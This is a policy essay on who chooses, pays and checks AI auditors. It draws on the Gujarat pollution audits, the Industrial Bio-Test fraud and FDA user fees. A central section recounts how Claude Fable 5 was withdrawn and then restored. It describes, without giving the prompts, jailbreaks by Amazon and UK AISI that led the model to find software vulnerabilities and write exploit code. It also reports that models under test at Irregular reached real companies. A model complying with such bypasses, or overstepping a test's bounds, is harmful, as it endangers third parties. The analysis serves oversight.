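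## Independent testing and who chooses and pays the tester

Governments have too few evaluators to examine every frontier model in depth, so many plans for regulating AI also rely on third-party evaluators. In most industries, the company being examined chooses and pays the third-party evaluator. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how badly this arrangement can distort the results.

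### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The original rules required audit teams to have qualified staff, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors that filed false reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Some reports cost as little as $200, which was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably did neither.

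*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. A lottery put 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, nearly twice what plants in the old system reported paying. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within two weeks, and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned $1,050 an audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

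Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some plants in the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely passed about 29% of readings.

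The new system cut false passes by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network the four researchers belong to, reports this as a 28% fall. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for them, so plants slightly over the limit had less reason to clean up. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few plants with very high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

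Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The trial could not separate the effects of its four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. An auditor that received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the money without doing better work. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor might profit from a reputation for leniency even if someone occasionally checked its work.

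Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. The polluting plants still pay for the audits, but the price is fixed, so they can no longer use the money to bargain.

### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories tested chemicals on animals for companies that needed safety data. In the early 1970s it was the largest private laboratory in the United States and ran more than a third of the toxicology tests done by the country's private laboratories. Its staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. A former assistant testified that his manager made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. The FDA noticed inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies in 1976. In 1983 a jury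 convicted three of its former officials of fraud.

Monsanto, a chemical company, was Industrial Bio-Test's largest customer. In 1975 the laboratory sent Monsanto a draft report that called one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals "slightly tumorigenic". According to company documents released in later lawsuits, Monsanto asked for the wording "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and the laboratory agreed. Paul Wright, one of the three men convicted, left Monsanto in 1970 to run the laboratory's toxicology department and returned two years later. The convictions concerned other products, including an antibacterial ingredient in soap.

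RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* reports that a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other companies. The FDA says it issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in June 1979, because inspections had found some safety studies too poorly conducted to rely on. A laboratory must now follow a written protocol, put one named person in charge of each study and keep the raw data. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people doing the study, must check their work. The FDA can inspect the laboratory and disqualify it.

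Other regulators adopted similar rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency did so for pesticides and toxic substances, and EPA (1983) traced its standards to the allegations against Industrial Bio-Test. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published its own principles in 1981, and its members agreed to accept one another's data from studies that followed those principles.

These rules made fraud harder to hide, because an inspector can compare a report with the records behind it. But the applicant could still choose and pay the laboratory, so the laboratory still had a reason to commit fraud. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, and other critics point to another fraud, at Craven Labs in the 1990s. They also object that Good Laboratory Practice does not guarantee that a study is scientifically sound, since a laboratory can keep perfect records of a test that was never likely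 to find anything.

### Who chooses and pays for AI auditors

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under a law the governor signed in July 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*).

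These conditions rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but they do not stop an auditor from hoping that the developer will hire it again, which was the problem in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a comparison of two credit rating agencies. Investors paid one agency, and the other was paid by the companies it rated. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

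The small number of frontier developers could make this worse. Suppose an AI auditor earns $2 million from each client, and an unfavourable report carries a 60% chance of losing that client. An honest unfavourable report then costs the auditor $1.2 million on average. Suppose also that repeat checks catch 20% of false reports, and that an auditor caught lying loses all its clients. Lying would cost an auditor with five clients $2 million on average, which is more than the honest report would cost, but it would cost an auditor with one client only $400,000, so that auditor has a financial reason to lie. If the authority assigned the auditors and fixed their fees, an honest report would cost them nothing, and a 20% chance of getting caught would deter even the auditor with one client.

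California has focused on who is qualified to assess AI. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state will designate independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI models (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls this the first framework of its kind in the country. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity (CIO Dive). Qualification should keep out auditors who lack the skills, but the auditors who filed the false reports in Gujarat were also certified.

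Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code also lets the developer choose the tester. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early enough and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic, but a developer could offer terms that few evaluators would accept and then report that it had found nobody. The European Commission could guard against this by keeping its own list of willing evaluators.

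The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor, but a company unhappy with its auditor could stop the audits without breaking the law.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government more say in choosing the tester. It would start with government examiners alone, because ARI sees no healthy market for private verifiers yet. Later, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each type of risk. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government could then compare their findings to measure leniency, and investigate if the verifiers that developers chose kept finding fewer problems than the assigned ones.

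The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that developers neither choose nor pay the tester. The proposal covers the classified assessments under Executive Order 14409, for which the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do not depend on developers' money because their government contracts restrict outside work.

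| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who receives the report | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant, at a negotiated price | Plant and regulator | Regulator, but rarely in practice |
| Gujarat, trial | Random draw | Central fund, at a fixed fee | Plant and regulator | Independent colleges, which repeat 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, whatever the findings | Developer, then the state with redactions | No routine repeat audit |
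| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Normally the developer | Developer, then the Commission's AI Office | Commission, which can evaluate the model itself |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Defense Department | Federal government | Agencies that make the decision | The same agencies |

The research centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. They already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check, and might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was faulty. They would still find it easier than a developer's contractor to resist pressure to pass a model. An authority worried about pressure from both sides could use one tester funded by the government and another funded from a pool that developers pay into.

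### Evaluators inside the company

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. ARI proposes something similar, a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. These evaluators could learn which tests the developer had abandoned and watch how it responded to worrying results. But if they were there only by invitation, the developer could ask them to leave.

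Embedded evaluators might also become too friendly with the people they supervise. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own trial gives some grounds for optimism, since auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, whereas an embedded evaluator might work beside the same engineers for months.

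An authority could regularly move embedded evaluators between companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work in either direction. Such a rule would have stopped Wright from going directly from Monsanto to the laboratory that tested its products, and back again.

### Who sees the report first

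In Illinois, the auditor will give its report to the developer. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask to see the report, the developer can still withhold the redacted passages. It must describe and justify each type of redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

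There may be good reason to keep a passage secret from the public, but the attorney general may need to read it to judge how serious a failure was. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain full reports sometimes, since the law exempts unredacted copies in officials' possession from public records requests. It would be simpler for the auditor to send officials the full report directly.

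The developer also needs a chance to correct mistakes before the report is final. An auditor might have tested an old checkpoint without realising it. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but prevent them from influencing the conclusions. It can be hard to tell a correction from an attempt to influence the conclusions, and Monsanto could have called its change to the 1975 report a correction. The auditor could send the draft to the developer and the authority on the same day, and the developer could reply in writing. The authority would then see the original wording and the reason for any change.

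### Checking the tester's work

AI laws have copied repeat measurement less than any other part of the Gujarat trial. The Illinois law requires a qualified auditor, a description of the audit's methods and the lead auditor's signature, but its audit provisions do not require anyone to repeat any of the work. They may make repetition difficult, because a developer can protect its secrets by stopping the auditor from copying documents, removing them or taking notes. A second auditor would then have little to compare with the first one's conclusions. A secure room at the developer's premises could hold the auditor's notes and test logs for an inspector to read later.

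Checking one audit in five would be too little for AI, because with five frontier developers it would mean one check a year. An authority could instead repeat a sample of the tests within every audit. If an auditor reported 50 tests and had falsified the results of five, an authority that repeated ten tests chosen at random would have a 69% chance of including at least one of the false results.

The results of a repeat test are harder to interpret for an AI model than for a chimney. The colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, and pollution limits are numbers. A second AI tester would need the same checkpoint and harness, and would have to run the test enough times to account for chance. Even then, if the first tester failed to draw out the model's full capabilities, the second might fail in the same way. The second tester should therefore repeat some tests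 exactly to check for false reporting, and use its own methods on others to see whether the first tester missed something.

Part of an audit is judgement, which nobody can check by repeating a measurement. In Illinois, the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. Two honest auditors could disagree about that. A developer could also comply fully with an undemanding framework and still release a dangerous model. ARI would never let private verifiers decide whether a framework is good enough, which it treats as a separate question from whether the developer follows it.

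Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which they recommend soon for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception, but they say neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. A regulator that receives a clean report today should therefore not take it as proof that the developer was honest.

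The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that the United States set up in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. That body decides who may audit, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. Several of the proposal's more than 40 contributors work for organisations that test AI models. These organisations would benefit from more demand for audits, but would also be subject to the stricter supervision that the proposal recommends.

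Supervision of testers has to cover the safety of their tests as well as the accuracy of their results. Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking abilities, ran tests in 2026 in which models reached real companies. UK AISI had the same kind of failure in its own tests, so public ownership does not rule out such failures. Checking a tester's scores would not prevent them, because a score can be accurate even if the model attacked an outsider during the test. An inspector would need to examine the test environment, including any route to the internet, before the test began.

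The tester should also have its own duty to report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois requires a developer to report such an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. If the tester noticed an incident and waited three weeks to tell the developer, the developer's 72 hours might not start until then. Requiring the tester to report directly would remove that delay, and would help if the developer wanted to keep the incident quiet.

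### Capacity, clearances and cost

A shortage of qualified testers is the most serious practical objection to compulsory audits. If a law requires more audits than good auditors can carry out, developers will hire bad ones. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits. ARI would give work to private verifiers only in areas where the government had certified that there were enough of them. The supply of qualified auditors would also limit random assignment, since an expert on software security may know little about pathogens. The authority could draw at random from the auditors qualified for each type of risk.

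Better pay might attract more auditors. In both years of the Gujarat trial, the fee covered the cost of doing the work properly, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. But AI expertise is much scarcer, and AI auditors compete for staff with the developers they audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could share an audit when none has all the necessary skills.

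Private auditors may also lack the security clearances to examine the most dangerous results. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the research centres it names already have secure facilities and suitable technical staff. It accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, and time could be the bigger problem given the executive order's 30-day limit. But much of an audit needs no clearance, so a private auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and kept the logs, and leave the results on weapons to a cleared team.

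Critics also worry that the cost of audits favours large firms. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue from a developer just above the Illinois threshold, but 0.05% from one with revenue of $10 billion. ARI's plan could burden small developers more, because it would cover any company that trains a sufficiently large model and spends at least $100 million a year on training. A $5 million audit would add 5% to the annual training costs of a company at that minimum.

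A common pool could remove much of this disadvantage. If five audits cost $25 million and developers contributed in proportion to their revenue, a developer with 1% of the group's revenue would pay $250,000. The Gujarat trial covered only small and medium-sized plants. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Those figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm that an AI audit would prevent.

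## How the evidence was used when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn and restored

Government and private testers had examined Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after another outsider reported a way to bypass its safeguards, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. The government had no power to license AI models, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which restrict what foreign countries and foreign nationals may receive.

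Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Lutnick's order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

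| Date | Decision | Who supplied the evidence | Who could check it | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Anthropic and outside testers, including UK AISI | UK AISI and the US government, which tested the safeguards before release | Anthropic's system card, with UK AISI's interim findings |
| 12 June | Commerce imposed export controls | Amazon researchers, and reportedly others | Officials, and Anthropic once it had seen a report | The order, through the press, but no government test results |
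| 26 June | Commerce let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 | Anthropic, in daily talks with officials | Commerce | A second letter, through the press, without technical findings |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | Anthropic, which had built a new classifier | CAISI, by Anthropic's account | Anthropic's summary and a short post by Lutnick |
| 1 July | Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public | Nobody supplied new evidence | Anyone who could query the model | Soon afterwards, Anthropic's draft scale for grading bypasses |

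### Amazon's report and the order to Anthropic

Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies also gave warnings.

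Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, and also competes with it for business customers. As an investor, Amazon had little to gain from getting Anthropic's best product withdrawn, which makes the report more believable, but as a competitor it might have gained a good deal. Officials could not determine whether the report was right by weighing these motives, and needed someone to repeat the test.

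White House AI adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". He added that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that Anthropic would not cooperate with a reasonable safety request (quoted in Reece, 2026). Officials reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

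That worry had some basis, because Anthropic itself had held back an earlier Mythos model over its hacking ability, and safeguards were the main thing keeping similar abilities from Fable 5's users. Attack methods were also improving. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, notes that UK AISI had developed a new attack in February for models whose inner workings the attacker can't see.

Anthropic gave a different account on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90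 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

The two accounts partly overlap. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relays a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The report supports Sacks's claim that officials made these requests, but does not establish how much evidence they showed Anthropic at the time.

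### Anthropic's tests of other models

Anthropic answered Amazon's report by giving the same tasks to other models. It said that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, an attacker would have gained nothing from Fable 5 in these cases.

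Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on an international export control agreement, read a copy of the research and reached a similar view. The researchers had given the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused at first, and they needed several manual steps to get the output they wanted. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. She got her copy from Anthropic but said the company was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article excerpted by Willison (2026). More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

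Their argument is convincing about the vulnerabilities in the report but less so about the method, because a way around the safeguards that works on easy, known flaws might also work on hard, unknown ones. The best test would have been to try Amazon's method on flaws that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic said the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it described covered only the flaws in the report.

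Going by Anthropic's description of Amazon's bypass, UK AISI had already found what looks like a more serious one. According to SC Media, the institute tested the launch version of Fable 5 and took a few hours to find a bypass for single questions about discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it could get the model to take several malicious steps with software tools, but not to complete a long attack. UK AISI warned that it had worked on a compressed schedule and that the time it took to find bypasses did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others.

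Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but anyone who thought a narrow bypass justified withdrawal had grounds to object before Amazon reported anything. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the US government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, officials changed their minds within days, either because Amazon had found something their own testers had missed or because they had adopted a stricter standard.

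### The new classifier and CAISI's opinion

While it negotiated, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic did not say how many times it had tried the technique or how well the classifier handled variations on it.

How much protection a 99% block rate gives depends on how often an attacker can try and how useful the answers that get through are. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic said the few answers that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also monitors use, so it might notice someone who kept trying. An authority would need the logs to judge how much protection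 the monitoring added.

The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic accepted this to stop behaviour it had described as routine defensive work. The government may therefore have been persuaded by something other than Anthropic's comparison with other models, which implied that Fable 5 needed no repair.

Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement about Fable 5. News reports overstated the evidence. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gave the block rate as 99.9%, and the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) said CAISI had "approved" the safeguards.

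The Commerce Department's fullest public explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also said no other department had needed to review the order.

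Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought well of even the old safeguards. Both could be accurate, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very capable model. CAISI might also have formed its opinion only after the order. A dated summary of CAISI's tests would resolve this, and it could leave out the details of the bypass.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", though no law required approval before release.

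### Anthropic's scale for grading bypasses

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of target or attack it works on;
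- how easily someone who knows the method can turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn the method.

The total gives a provisional level, which the grader may raise but not lower. If the bypass gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the grader assigns level 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A bypass that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same bypass would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

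Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's bypass would also score 0. That score depends almost entirely on the comparison with other models, which Anthropic ran, so an authority using the scale would want to run the comparison itself.

Comparing a bypass with existing tools also creates a problem when several developers sell equally dangerous models. Suppose five models can each break into hospital networks, and attackers know a way round the safeguards on all of them. Each developer could say its bypass adds nothing to what attackers can already do with the other four models, and all five bypasses would score 0. That reasoning might suit one developer deciding what to repair first, but an authority could restrict all five models.

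The scale would still have given Anthropic and the government a common way to describe their disagreement. It does not specify the level at which a government should withdraw a model, and Anthropic calls it an early draft.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It had shown the government what the models could do, and it limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The wider release followed in July. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described the government's reviews as unsustainable.

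Reviewing a model before release is less disruptive than withdrawing it afterwards. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new product, whereas Anthropic's customers, including hospitals and companies in Britain, lost one they were already using. But the government issued no public order against GPT-5.6 and named no bypass or other fault, so outsiders had even less information than they did with Fable 5. Anthropic published its tests while contesting an order, and a developer that agrees to wait has less reason to argue its case in public.

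The law did not require OpenAI to cooperate, but after watching Anthropic lose two models in one evening, OpenAI could reasonably have treated a request as close to an instruction. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

### Which evidence would have been enough

The legal reason given in the order of 12 June was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. It did not mention Amazon's bypass in any detail. According to Semafor, officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

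Evidence about who is using a model differs from evidence about what its safeguards block. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. That order makes more sense if officials were mainly concerned about Mythos 5's users, whose list they had approved, than if they were mainly concerned about bypasses. They may have had a different concern for each model, but in his second letter Lutnick said only that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and did not address Fable 5.

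In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with safeguards that allow it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get Fable 5 to do something similar. Officials might have decided that this kind of search was harmless after all, or it might never have been their main reason for acting.

On the public record, a company with commercial ties to Anthropic supplied the main evidence against Fable 5, and Anthropic supplied much of the evidence for it. No published criterion connected this evidence to the government's decisions. This makes it hard to rule out other motives, but it doesn't prove that officials were wrong to act, since they may have had good evidence that they kept secret. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Sacks denied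 that past disagreements with the department had influenced the order.

In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the result was a licensing system in disguise, possibly worse than an openly declared one. He opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but points out that a system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. He is right that nobody outside the talks could tell what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or what later made it safe enough. His claim that companies will probably be punished for refusing the voluntary tests fits this case less well, because Anthropic had taken part in testing before release and Fable 5 was still withdrawn.

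The administration's best defense is that it acted quickly and reversed itself within three weeks. An emergency can justify officials in acting before they write down their reasons, but they could have published those reasons afterwards. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Mayer Brown notes that the department had previously said that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export.

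Members of Congress asked for the missing criteria. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations behind the order and to ask whether the department had held other models to the same standard and what would persuade it to lift the controls (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). On 3 August, five senators asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated bypass from an unacceptable capability, and how a company could submit evidence in its defence (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). If Anthropic had had answers to these questions in June, it would have known whether to spend its two weeks improving a classifier, vetting Mythos 5's users or testing Amazon's method on harder targets.

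## Who pays for and employs the reviewers

CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress. In a June 2026 announcement, Anthropic quoted CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards and offered to lend government testers some of its own staff and computing power. Other regulators have long been short of reviewers too. US drug and nuclear regulators charge applicants for reviews, and the aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees do part of the reviewing. Both arrangements can give an industry influence over its regulator.

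### How drug user fees work

Before 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines won their first approval outside the United States, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) explains that Congress wanted the fees to add to the FDA's public funding, and that the FDA agreed to meet performance goals in return.

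The main goals are deadlines. By 1997 the FDA had to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of applications for especially promising drugs within six. A later agreement cut the standard target to ten months. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing the drug or asking for more evidence, and if it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a developer could release its model if the NSA missed its deadline.

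In the 2025 fiscal year, a drug company paid the FDA $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data, and an annual fee of just over $400,000 for each approved product, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. The company pays the application fee whatever the FDA decides, and the consultant Steven Grossman says in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fee does not buy approval.

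Approving another drug doesn't increase the FDA's revenue from annual fees, though these fees look more suspicious because companies pay them only for approved drugs. Annual fees have supplied about 80% of the programme's revenue since a 2017 law. The FDA calculates its total revenue first and then divides it among the companies expected to pay, so one more approved drug slightly lowers everyone else's fee.

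Industry has more influence when the law comes up for renewal every five years. The FDA negotiates its new goals with the companies, and Congress must then pass a law to continue the fees. The current law expires on 30 September 2027, and so do most of the FDA's other fee programmes, which together supply about half its budget. Congress can hardly let them lapse, so it is under pressure to accept most of what the FDA and industry have agreed.

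This time the FDA and industry needed 127 negotiating sessions, according to *BIO 2026* (Orelli, 2026). Patient and consumer groups met the agency separately. The seventh of these meetings, a half-hour video call in May, served to confirm that the talks with industry had ended, according to the FDA's minutes (2026). The FDA published the proposed agreement in August and took comments until 16 October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

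The PDUFA VIII proposal would let the FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, to resolve problems found when inspecting a factory. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) adds that the accompanying legislation would halve the application fee for companies that ran an early trial in the United States. That discount has little to do with the cost of reviewing a drug. When an agency depends on Congress to pass a fee law, people use that law to pursue other aims.

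Most other drug agencies rely on industry more heavily than the FDA does. Demasi (2022) compared six of them in *From FDA to MHRA*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ.

| Agency | Share of funding from industry |
|---|---|
| Australia | 96% |
| European Medicines Agency | 89% |
| United Kingdom | 86% |
| Japan | 85% |
| United States (drug review) | 65% |
| Canada | 50.5% |

An agency that gets most of its money from industry can still review evidence closely. Demasi found that only the American and Japanese agencies routinely received data on individual patients. Japan's agency gets 85% of its money from industry, while Canada's, which did not routinely receive such data, gets about half.

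### Drugs approved just before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested whether deadlines lead to worse decisions. It found that after the 1992 act, the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks before each deadline. It also compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

The late approvals had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's most serious warning label (1.2 to 20.5). If 2% of the other drugs had been withdrawn, the first ratio would mean that about 10% of the late approvals were withdrawn. The intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare.

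FDA staff replied in the same journal that the researchers had put some drugs in the wrong group, and that the differences were not statistically significant after correction. Carpenter and his colleagues accepted some corrections but said the pattern still held. In 2012 Carpenter and another group of co-authors published a larger analysis, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

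The comparison could mislead even with perfect data. Reviewers take longer over doubtful drugs, so those drugs would tend to still be undecided at the deadline, and they might cause more trouble no matter when the FDA approved them. The 2012 analysis suggested that deadlines might also do harm themselves, by cutting short the discussion late in a review.

The bunching of approvals around the FDA's deadlines is easier to believe than the size of the harm. The Chamber of Commerce reports that the median approval now takes 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. These times equal the FDA's current targets of ten and six months plus the two months it takes to accept an application.

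In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated the value of the faster reviews. Using drug sales, they calculated that patients and companies gained $14 billion to $31 billion because the act brought drugs to market earlier. They converted this gain into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They then counted the harm from every drug submitted in the act's first ten years that was later withdrawn for safety reasons. Assuming the act caused all of this harm, the loss was at most 56,000 years of life, less than half the lowest estimate of the gain.

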